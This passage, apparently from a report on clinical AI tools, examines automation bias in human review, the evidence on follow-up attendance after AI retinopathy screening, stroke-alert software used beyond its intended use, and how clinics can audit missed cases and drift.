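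A tool can improve average results and still make its own errors harder to catch. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists were better at distinguishing cancers from normal cases with AI support, across 150 mammograms. That result is compatible with the findings of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately chose many cases that the software had got wrong. A clinic needs the average result to decide whether to use the tool, and the result on the tool's errors to decide how far to rely on the reviewer.

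### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together (370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan). On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI where the AI outperformed people. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence reliably helped.

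This is discouraging for premise 4, because organisations often buy a tool because it outperforms their staff. But the meta-analysis uses a demanding standard, since a reviewer can catch some dangerous errors and still lower the overall score by overruling correct answers. The review may be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much worse than the ones it adds. Many of the experiments also used tasks such as predicting house prices, where the person looked again at the same information and could not order a further test.

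Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and argue that most gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies told participants which answers had been right.

The researchers compared human-AI combinations with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, and measured the difference in standard deviations. Combinations scored 0.12 higher in studies with feedback and 0.17 lower in studies without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The pattern was stronger where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, combinations scored 0.31 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.11 lower. With both explanations and feedback,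 they scored 0.30 higher, though the interval ran from 0.18 lower to 0.48 higher.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result. Feedback is still a sensible explanation, since people need to know when the AI was wrong to learn to recognise its errors. Many reviewers do not get this information. A clinician who approves an eye referral may never hear what the specialist found, and a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag usually learns of the mistake only if the disease appears later.

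### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can make matters worse. His argument has four steps.

Governments treat human oversight as a reason to allow tools they would otherwise distrust. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The sample was not random, and ten of the documents concern controversial risk assessments in US courts and child protection. But the pattern is not just American, since the collection includes laws from several continents.

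Green then argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight. They accept wrong answers, overrule right ones, and often trust the tool more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The experiments with wrong advice support Green's argument, although Berger and colleagues would reply that people might do better with feedback.

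Green is mostly concerned with predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The outcome has not happened yet, so a judge or child protection worker usually has to review much the same information the tool used. A doctor, however, can often test whether a patient has the disease, so this step in Green's argument is much weaker for tools whose answer leads to a new examination.

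Human review can make a tool useful even when the tool is too flawed to use by itself. In the Manila tuberculosis screening project, only about 15% of the people the software referred turned out to have confirmed tuberculosis. Treating all of them on the software's answer alone would be wrong, but the software is useful because a laboratory test comes next. Green's conclusion in the third step, that human review cannot rescue such a tool, holds when the reviewer has no better evidence than the tool.

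Green's final argument is that ineffective review itself does harm. It reassures the public, which reduces scrutiny of the tool, and it shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises the same concern about blame and points out that failures are often outside the reviewer's control. But Green relies here on examples and official statements, which show that agencies use human review as a defence but not how often it leads them to adopt a bad tool.

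People who accept much of this criticism disagree about the remedy. Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, provide evidence that the proposed review works, and obtain public approval before using it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also warn against simply adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, and recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, takes nearly the opposite view from Green, objecting that lawmakers insist on human involvement despite considerable evidence that automation works. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that oversight is still a necessary safeguard, even though current rules rest on doubtful assumptions about human judgement.

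Green's demand for evidence seems right on any of these views. An agency that relies on human review should be able to estimate *c* and *d* for its own reviewers when they can see the tool's answer, because otherwise it does not know whether the review makes anyone safer.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. The Milan radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it the available protection that requires the fewest resources. In one of the DermaSensor studies, doctors who decided first changed a wrong "do not refer" to "refer" about five times as often as they dropped a correct referral.

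People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their answers after seeing the AI's. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

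A stricter version would stop reviewers from withdrawing a "refer" they gave before seeing the AI's answer. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, that rule would have kept the readers' sensitivity on the missed cancers at about 71% or higher. It would also have preserved their original false alarms, so their specificity on the wrongly marked mammograms could not have risen above 21%.

General warnings and training seem less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, but the medical task was invented. In research summarised by *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were still misled.

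A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the warning can help when the other models detect the error. However, the researchers planted these errors, and the models may be less likely to detect natural errors that they would also make.

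Inserted test cases are a way to measure reviewers and keep them alert. A clinic could mix 50 known false alarms into ordinary work. If a reviewer catches 40, *c* is 80%, plus or minus about 11 points. The psychological argument for inserting cases is that people miss more of what they rarely see. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard professor Wolfe notes that false negatives rise as a disease becomes less common among the images. Inserted cases would make errors seem more common, but this is only indirect evidence that they would improve review. The cases also take time to review and might make reviewers too suspicious.

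Limits on workload also rest on indirect evidence. A reviewer with one hour for the 270 flags in the invented example has 13 seconds for each. Raising the threshold to halve the false alarms would allow 20 seconds, but the tool would probably miss more cases. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more, so a limit based only on the number of cases would not account for this extra reading time.

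A second reviewer can help remove false alarms or keep real cases, depending on whether both reviewers must confirm a flag or either one can. Suppose a tool flags 90 real cases and 180 false alarms, and each reviewer rejects 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases. If their errors are independent and both must confirm a flag, about 7 false alarms and 73 real cases remain. If either can confirm it, about 65 false alarms and 89 real cases remain. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people who see the same answer from the same tool are unlikely to make independent errors.

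The largest test of a second reviewer comes from US breast screening. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an abstract from the vendor DeepHealth, describes a system at 109 facilities in which software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist and a breast specialist then reviewed possible missed findings. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. These figures imply an increase from about 3.1 to 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened.

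General radiologists benefited, while breast specialists showed no significant change. This fits the idea that the second reviewer supplied skill the general radiologists lacked. But the study compared results before and after the whole system was introduced, so it cannot separate the specialist's contribution from the software's.

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff overrule a tool. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society, that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and both *c* and *d* may fall. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements would make the burden more equal.

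*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, then counting how often the clinician switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These counts are probably more informative than a written justification, but they require someone to establish the correct answer later. A clinic that never learns what happened to the patients whose flags it dismissed cannot calculate *d*.

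## Whether the follow-up takes place

Premise 5 is that the follow-up takes place. The IDx-DR label covers little more than the advice to see a specialist. Someone then has to book the appointment, the patient has to attend, and the specialist has to treat the eye if necessary, but patients drop out at every step.

### How many people go

*Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,121 eye examinations in a Pennsylvania primary care network between 2017 and 2019. Clinic staff took the photographs, ophthalmologists graded them remotely, and each examination ended with advice to see an eye-care provider. Only 32.3% led to a visit within 180 days. The examinations did not use AI, so the low follow-up rate is not evidence against AI tools, but more accurate grading would not have raised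 it.

The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could count visits to outside practices only if the paperwork had reached the patient's file. Many of the referrals were also for other problems, such as suspected glaucoma. Among patients with more than mild retinopathy or deposits in the macula, roughly the group that IDx-DR is meant to flag, 37.7% attended.

Among patients whose photographs were missing or unreadable, 28.2% attended follow-up. At that rate, most patients who get "no result" go without follow-up, as they would after a "no", even in a clinic that refers all of them.

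Some patients may never have heard their result. For about one examination in six, the records show no contact with the patient afterwards, and only 22.4% of those examinations led to a visit. Having a referral on file had no clear association with attendance once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The effect of booking is harder to assess, because a referral on file may be only a message from one clinic to another rather than an appointment the patient has agreed to keep.

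Programmes that use AI can lose even more people before follow-up. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes screening at a community health centre in Punjab, India, that referred 64 of 343 patients. A month later the researchers phoned those 64, trying each up to three times, and reached 28. They counted nine people (14% of the 64) who had gone to an ophthalmologist.

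That count could be too low, because some of the 36 people who did not answer may have gone. But the paper also reports that five people went to facilities with no eye care, so the number who had a proper examination may be closer to four. Of the 19 who answered and had not gone, 11 gave the harvest as the reason.

*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same rate among people aged 60 and over in Punjab, where 23 of 159 followed the advice. This evidence is only partly separate, because one of the study's two sites was the same health centre in the same months of 2022. The pandemic also disrupted services during the study. In interviews, patients and health workers described poor knowledge of the disease, difficult journeys and cost.

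### Why the ACCESS trial's 22% measures something else

ACCESS, a randomised trial of IDx-DR among young people with diabetes in Baltimore, seems to show a much better result. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of the 25 participants the software flagged (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the control group.

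The two percentages describe people in different situations. Staff sent all 83 people in the control group for a routine eye examination without testing them first, and most had no reason to think anything was wrong. The 25 people in the AI group had just learned that they might have eye disease, so they were probably more willing to go.

Of all 81 people in the AI group, 16 (20%) saw an eye-care provider because of a flag, and of all 83 in the control group, 18 (22%) saw one for a routine check. The software did not increase the number of visits. It examined all 81 people on the spot, and the visits went to those it had flagged, whereas none of the 18 control patients who went turned out to have the disease. This is a real benefit of testing people in the clinic, but it does not show that AI makes patients more likely to keep an appointment. The 64% is also imprecise because it is based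 on only 25 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 81%.

### Does an immediate answer bring more people in?

The usual explanation for better follow-up attendance after AI screening is that patients get their results sooner. The software produces a result while the patient is still in the clinic, so staff can explain it face to face. When a person grades the photographs elsewhere, the patient gets the result days or weeks later.

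The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested this most directly. The software flagged 275 people, and the researchers randomly assigned them to hear the result at once or to wait three to five days for a human grader. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended follow-up, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. This is a difference of 12 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 24 points. Besides timing, the groups differed in how they were contacted, with the first group receiving a colour-coded report in person and the second getting text messages and phone calls.

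A larger trial in Tanzania, which enrolled 2,378 people, supports the same conclusion. LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that, among those with retinopathy serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

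Part of that gap may come from when the trial started counting. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), the eight weeks started at screening, but patients in the standard group would wait two to four weeks for a result, leaving them only four to six weeks to attend. A longer period might have narrowed the difference. The AI group also received counselling in person, while the standard group received it by telephone, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of faster results.

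The Pennsylvania records make it less likely that the effect is due to speed alone. Attendance was 37.6% when staff contacted the patient on the same or next day and 35.1% when they did so 15 to 30 days later. It fell to 27.3% when contact came in the second month and 22.3% when it came after that. Contact within a month seems to matter, but immediate contact had little advantage over contact later in that month. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, though, and those who are easy to reach by phone may also be more likely to keep appointments.

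Two meta-analyses have combined the studies, and both happen to report a main result of 1.89. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports an odds ratio, which compares the odds of attending (the number who went divided by the number who did not) between groups. Its figure combines attendance at regular eye screening with attendance at visits after a referral. About 87% of the 20,108 patients came from a single study of regular screening. For the four studies of visits after a referral, the odds ratio was 4.04, with a 95% interval from 1.87 to 8.71.

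That odds ratio corresponds to less than a fourfold increase in attendance, because odds ratios are larger than ratios of percentages when an outcome is common. In Rwanda, attendance was 1.3 times as high with an immediate result, while the odds ratio was 1.62. The four studies also include ACCESS, whose control group was mismatched, and a US study that made the same kind of comparison against patients from an earlier period.

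Leigh and colleagues' figure of 1.89 is a ratio of percentages, so it means attendance was nearly twice as high with AI. They rate the evidence as low certainty because results varied widely across the six studies. Attendance was 37 and 42 percentage points higher with AI in the two studies that compared flagged patients with people sent for routine examinations, and roughly 12 to 24 points higher in the four that compared AI with human grading. Some of those four also added reminders or treatment advice to the AI pathway. The lower range is the better guide for a clinic that already has human graders. The researchers point out that a human grader on site could also give an immediate result.

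An immediate result probably helps patients attend follow-up, since two randomised trials agree. But half the flagged patients in Rwanda still did not attend, and a prompt result does not remove obstacles such as harvest work.

### How many cases the whole pathway catches

A case counts for little until a specialist sees it, so the useful figure for a screening programme combines the tool's accuracy with attendance:

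cases found and seen = sensitivity × attendance.

If IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% is combined with Pennsylvania's attendance of 32.3%, about 28% of people with the disease would be flagged and attend follow-up. With the 64% attendance from ACCESS, the figure is about 56%. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine one trial's accuracy with attendance in other programmes with different patients. The calculation also assumes that people with the disease are as likely to attend as those flagged by mistake. With the 37.7% attendance among Pennsylvania patients with more serious retinopathy, the figure would be 33%.

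Of 100 people with the disease, the software in the first calculation misses 13, and another 59 get a correct "detected" result but do not see a specialist. Replacing the software with one that missed nobody would raise the number seen from 28 to 32. The clinic could get the same gain with the existing tool by raising attendance from 32.3% to 37%. At these attendance rates, a reminder system may get more patients to a specialist than the few points of sensitivity that developers compete over.

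The Tanzanian trial measured the combined figure directly. Independent graders decided who had the disease, and the total included everyone they identified, even those the software missed. The 35.9% is therefore the share of all those people who saw a specialist within eight weeks. That is double the standard group's rate, but nearly two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist had still not seen one by then.

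There is little evidence on whether a visit leads to treatment. In *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*, an optometrist referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist, and the researchers could find out what happened to only 25. Seven of those had retinopathy. Two received injections into the eye and one had laser treatment.

Treatment often takes more than one appointment. *Impact of Prior Diabetic Retinal Screening on Hospitalization and Ophthalmic Follow-Up* used US billing codes to follow patients with newly diagnosed proliferative retinopathy. Within 90 days, 62.5% of those with a record of earlier screening had returned for another eye examination, compared with 26.8% of those without one. People who go for screening may be more used to seeing doctors, so the difference does not prove that screening brings patients back.

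Estimates of whether AI screening is worth its cost often leave out attendance. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 economic analyses. Seven did not discuss attendance after referral, and two assumed that everyone attends. One that did consider it used attendance rates of 19% for rural China and 57% for its cities. A model will overstate how much sight any screening saves if it assumes perfect attendance, and it may understate the advantage of AI if it assumes the same attendance with and without AI.

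### The queue at the specialist's clinic

Higher attendance can create a different problem if the clinic doesn't have room for everyone referred. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 5% of them with the disease, a tool like IDx-DR refers 132, of whom 88 are healthy. If a programme screens 1,000 such people every month, everyone referred attends, and the local eye clinic has room for only 60 new patients, 72 people a month are left without an appointment.

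If 32.3% of referred patients attend, 43 arrive each month and the clinic can see them all. If the programme doubles attendance to 64%, 84 people want an appointment each month and the queue grows by 24. After six months, nearly 150 people are waiting, and a new patient waits about ten weeks. Two-thirds of the people in the queue are healthy. Without the false alarms, only 28 people a month would need an appointment and there would be no queue.

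So poor attendance can hide a shortage of specialists, and a programme that improves attendance may expose it. The clinic also can't put urgent cases first if the only result it receives is "detected". Long waits may also discourage patients from attending. Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues cite a Californian study in which patients were less likely to attend when the appointment was further away, though clinics also tend to give the earliest appointments to the most urgent cases.

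Unreadable photographs can lead to more referrals than false alarms do. In three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, 29% to 58% of the images were ungradable, and all three programmes referred patients for at least some of these. In the IDx-DR trial, where operators could use eye drops, only about 4% of participants had no result. A clinic that skips the drops to save time may create more work for the specialist.

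Whether the tool lengthens the queue for specialists depends on what it replaces. If doctors previously sent every patient with diabetes to a specialist, sending only 132 out of 1,000 greatly reduces the specialist's workload. Rahmati and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Bangladesh in which autonomous AI raised productivity in diabetic eye examinations by 40%. If most patients previously had no examination, nearly all 132 referrals are new work for the specialist.

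### Ways to get more patients to the specialist

Several simple measures have better evidence than one might expect, though some of it comes from glaucoma screening. *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a trial of automated text reminders for people with diabetes in rural China. *From Algorithm to Care* covers a New York trial of patient navigators, who help people arrange and get to appointments, and a programme in Odisha, India, that screened people in the community and at its own hospital.

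| Measure | Evidence | Attended with it | Attended without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text reminders in the week of the appointment | Randomised trial, rural China | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Patient navigators | Randomised trial, New York (glaucoma) | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| Immediate result | Randomised trial, Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Immediate result and counselling in person | Randomised trial, Tanzania | 35.9% | 18.2% |
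| Specialist in the same hospital | Comparison without randomisation, Odisha (glaucoma) | 96.0% | 58.2% |

The rows cannot be used to rank the measures, because the patients and starting points differ. Text messages are the obvious place to begin, since they cost very little and the gain in China was large, but someone has to book the appointment before a message can remind the patient of it. Navigators cost far more, and a clinic would have to decide whether 14 more visits per 100 referrals justify their salaries.

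The 96% in Odisha is the most striking figure but the least reliable, because people whom the hospital screened had already made the journey, and many may have come because of an eye problem. Even so, having a specialist on site spares patients a second trip, a second day off work and a second decision to go. Where a specialist visits only occasionally, a programme could schedule its screening for the day of the visit. None of these studies tested same-day booking on its own, and the Pennsylvania result on referrals suggests that booking helps only if the patient leaves with a definite time and place.

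In Pennsylvania, the patients with the worst records of missing appointments made up only about a quarter of everyone who failed to attend, so a clinic that phoned only them to save effort would miss most of the people it needed to reach. These patients, about a quarter of the total, did attend less often, at 25.7% compared with 35.8% of those with the best records.

No trial cited here tested a tracking list, which records each referral until the patient has been seen, but a clinic probably needs one. The South African researchers did not know what had happened to 54 of their 79 patients, and the team in Punjab could not reach 36 of its 64. With a tracking list, a clinic can phone patients who have not gone to their follow-up and calculate its own attendance rate instead of relying on the one from Pennsylvania.

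## Keeping use within the tested bounds

Premise 6 is that clinics use a tool only as intended. Outside its intended use, the tool still gives a yes-or-no answer, but nobody has measured how often that answer is wrong.

### What goes wrong outside each limit

Age limits often reflect the ages for which developers had enough data. IDx-DR is for people aged 22 and over, and its trial enrolled nobody younger. DermaSensor is for people aged 40 and over. People recorded as aged 20 to 39 made up fewer than 8% of the patients in its training data, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. Skin cancer is also rarer at those ages, so a larger share of the device's "Investigate Further" results would be false alarms even if it were equally accurate.

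IDx-DR excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy. Disease that needs a referral would be much more common among them, so more of the "not detected" results would be wrong. A doctor following a patient with known retinopathy also needs to know whether it has got worse, and the tool's result may not show this. A patient who went from moderate to severe disease would get "detected" both times.

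A different camera can change the colour, sharpness or width of the photograph. The quality check would reject some unsuitable photographs, but a photograph can pass and still leave out damage at the edge of the retina. The FDA's regulation therefore requires makers to measure how much results vary with the camera and its operator.

DermaSensor's label excludes palms, soles, ears, genitals, the skin under nails and anything within a centimetre of the eye. It also excludes scars, tattoos, sunburn and patches that a doctor has already biopsied. The device analyses light that scatters back from the skin, so thick skin or tattoo ink might change the signal whether or not there is a cancer.

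Excluding palms, soles and nails matters most for people with dark skin, whose melanomas often appear there. Also, only 11 of the roughly 1,070 patients in the training data were recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types. Under the label, doctors should refer patients with pigmented patches on darker skin mainly on the basis of their own clinical concern, so the device adds little to the decision.

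DermaSensor is intended for doctors who are not dermatologists. Dermatologists are already better at recognising skin cancer, so for them the device might add mostly false alarms. Patients using it at home would have too little expertise, because the device is only for patches that a doctor already finds suspicious.

The intended purpose of a tool is the hardest limit to enforce. Software could reject photographs from the wrong camera, but it cannot detect when a doctor starts using its answer for a different purpose.

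### How a stroke alert becomes a diagnosis

The FDA authorised stroke-alert software only to bring some scans to a specialist's attention sooner, and every scan still needs its usual reading. In April 2022 it sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know this. The FDA warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The letter doesn't describe any cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurred.

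The FDA stressed that a scan without an alert may still show a blocked artery, and told providers to check which arteries their software covers. Coverage differs between products. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI Software for Large Vessel Occlusion Detection on CT Angiography* describes one that covers only the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* (2025) describes another that also covers the second segment. If a hospital changes supplier, the absence of an alert may therefore apply to a different set of arteries.

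In July 2023 the FDA added the study *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion … Algorithms* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) to its letter. The study had first appeared online that May. The researchers compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for consecutive scans of patients with suspected stroke at two hospitals, each using a different product.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
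|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans for which the software gave no result | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Sensitivity reported by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
| Measured sensitivity, internal carotid and first middle cerebral segment | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| With the second middle cerebral segment added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| With all the large vessel segments studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital B, the software's sensitivity was slightly above its manufacturer's figure in the arteries where it works best, and fell only when the researchers counted other arteries. At hospital A, the other product's sensitivity was nearly 12 points below its manufacturer's figure even in the arteries where it works best. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023), whose members worked on the study, describes both products as performing about as reported in the largest arteries, which seems generous to the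 product at hospital A.

At either hospital, the software would have raised no alert for about 40 of every 100 patients with a blockage in one of these arteries. These patients lose only the extra speed if a radiologist reads their scans as usual, but they may miss out on treatment if doctors take the lack of an alert to mean that the scan is clear. The true number may be higher, because Kunst and colleagues relied on the radiology reports, so a blockage that both the radiologist and the software missed would count as a correct "no".

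Later studies found the same drop outside the largest arteries. *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection* (Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues, 2024) tested Viz.ai's software on 3,576 patients at one stroke centre. The software caught 91% of blockages in the large arteries at the front of the brain. That fell to 73% when the count also included large arteries at the back, and to 65% when it included medium-sized arteries instead of those at the back.

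The same product can also perform very differently from one hospital to another. A study in San Jose, California, ran software from Viz.ai and its rival RapidAI on the same 1,523 suspected strokes. RapidAI's *DUEL Study published in AJNR* reports that of 147 blockages in the large front arteries, RapidAI's software flagged 144 and Viz.ai's flagged 108, or 73.5%. The study counted severe narrowing as a blockage, which may explain part of the gap between Viz.ai's 73.5% and the 91% that Sriwastwa and colleagues found. RapidAI has an interest in publicising the result, though a hospital team did the research.

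*Catch More or Call Fewer?* (Alkhaldi, Javed and colleagues), a conference paper that pooled 18 studies, found a smaller difference in sensitivity, 85% for RapidAI and 75% for Viz.ai. Viz.ai had the higher specificity, 95% compared with 87%. Only five of the studies tested Viz.ai, so differences between hospitals may account for some of these gaps. A hospital that wants to know how many strokes its own software misses will have to measure it.

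Doctors can treat alerts as diagnoses partly because the alerts arrive so quickly. In the FDA's evidence, Viz.ai's alerts reached specialists in about 7 minutes. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, a study of RapidAI's product, gives average radiology report times of 31 minutes before the hospital introduced the tool and 22 minutes afterwards. If those times are typical, a stroke doctor has only the software's answer for about 15 minutes, while the patient's chances worsen.

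ACR adds that alerts usually reach doctors' phones through the manufacturer's app, with little or no warning that they are only for triage. The treating doctor may see the result before a radiologist checks it, and at some hospitals no expert is available to read the scan immediately.

About half the alerts in the study of RapidAI's product were false, but doctors can correct a mistaken alert fairly easily because it gives them a reason to open the scan. Without an alert, nobody has that reason to look. The scan may be clear, but the software may also have missed a blockage, failed to process the scan, or been used on a scan with a blockage in an artery it does not cover. Diagnostic Imaging's *Comparative AI Study Shows Merits of RapidAI LVO Software in Stroke Detection* reports that the San Jose researchers attributed 23% of Viz.ai's misses to processing failures when they first presented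 their results. IDx-DR notifies the clinic when it has no result, and stroke software could do the same by sending a message whenever it cannot analyse a scan.

Doctors may also learn from experience to trust the software when it gives no alert. Most patients with a suspected stroke do not have a blocked large artery, so 97% to 98% of scans without an alert have no such blockage, according to Alkhaldi and colleagues. A doctor who checked 40 of these scans would find about one blockage, even if the software missed a quarter of all blockages.

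### Why wrong "no" answers stay hidden

A specialist's examination reveals a false alarm, but nobody examines the patient after a wrong "no". If a clinic finds retinopathy a year after a "not detected" result, it usually can't tell whether the software missed the disease or the disease developed later. If the patient doesn't come back, the clinic won't learn of the error.

The clinic's own records can therefore be misleading. They may contain dozens of false alarms and hardly any misses, which makes the tool look too cautious. Staff might respond by raising the threshold if the tool allows it, and so miss more cases without knowing it.

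Reports of adverse events do not solve this problem. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. The vast majority concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Someone has to notice an error before reporting it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a screening tool rarely misses disease. Nash and colleagues also expect adverse-event reporting to be insufficient for X-rays that nobody reads.

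### Checking a random sample of "no" answers

The remedy is to examine some of the people the tool cleared. Suppose a share *p* of its "no" answers are wrong, and a clinic checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, the clinic needs this chance to be 5% or less at that limit. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

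*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the clinic checks 600 "no" answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 0.8% (4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers checked). To bring the limit back to 0.5%, it would need to check about 950 answers in total and find no further errors.

Even a good tool may fail such a test. In the earlier example, where 5% of 1,000 people had the disease, a tool like IDx-DR cleared 868 people and was wrong about 6 of them, or 0.7%. A clinic that checked 600 of the tool's "no" answers should therefore expect to find about four errors. It makes more sense to compare the result with the rate expected from the trial than to insist on zero errors.

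When a disease is rare, an audit of the tool's "no" answers can find no errors even if the tool's sensitivity is poor. Suppose 6 in 1,000 people have a cancer and the tool misses half of them. Only about 3 in 1,000 of its "no" answers are wrong, so an audit of 600 has about a one in six chance of finding no errors. The clinic would then report an error rate below 0.5% for "no" answers, even though the tool misses half of the cancers. To avoid this, the clinic should also estimate the number of missed cases and compare it with the number found.

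The limit also depends on how many of the tool's misses the reviewer catches. If a radiologist rereading the images would spot only 80% of them, 600 clean cases support a limit of about 0.6% rather than 0.5%. Mixing flagged cases into the sample and hiding the tool's answers would help keep the reviewer alert. A fresh examination gives better evidence but is harder to arrange. If cleared people attended an eye examination at the 32.3% rate seen in Pennsylvania, the clinic would have to invite almost 1,900 of them to examine 600, and those who came might not be typical.

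Stroke software is much easier to audit as long as hospitals use it as intended. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, so the hospital only has to compare the radiologists' reports with the software's alerts, as Kunst and colleagues did. Hospitals would lose this check if their radiologists stopped reading scans that triggered no alert.

### When patients, equipment or software change

A tool's performance can change after an audit even if the tool itself does not. This is called drift. Nash and colleagues list several causes, including changes in the patient population, the imaging equipment and the criteria for diagnosis. A clinic that opens a branch in a neighbourhood with older residents or replaces its scanner may unintentionally start using the tool outside the tested bounds.

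An AI tool can perform much worse in a new setting. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 whose area under the curve was above 0.95 on public datasets but 0.70 in hospitals. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

The share of people the tool flags is the easiest number to monitor, but it is much better for detecting a rise in false alarms than a rise in misses. In the same example, where 5% of people have the disease, the tool flags 132 of 1,000 people. If its specificity fell from 90.7% to 85%, it would flag 186, which staff would notice. If its sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, it would flag 118. Staff would probably not notice that drop, because the number commonly varies by 11 in either direction by chance, but the tool would be missing 20 of the 50 cases instead of 6.

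Makers choose their software updates, so they can agree on rules for them with the regulator in advance. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA required IDx to write a protocol specifying how large a software change must be to need a new submission before the new version goes on sale. IDx can make smaller improvements without waiting for the FDA. Setting the limit beforehand also stops a company from deciding what counts as a small change after seeing the new version's results.

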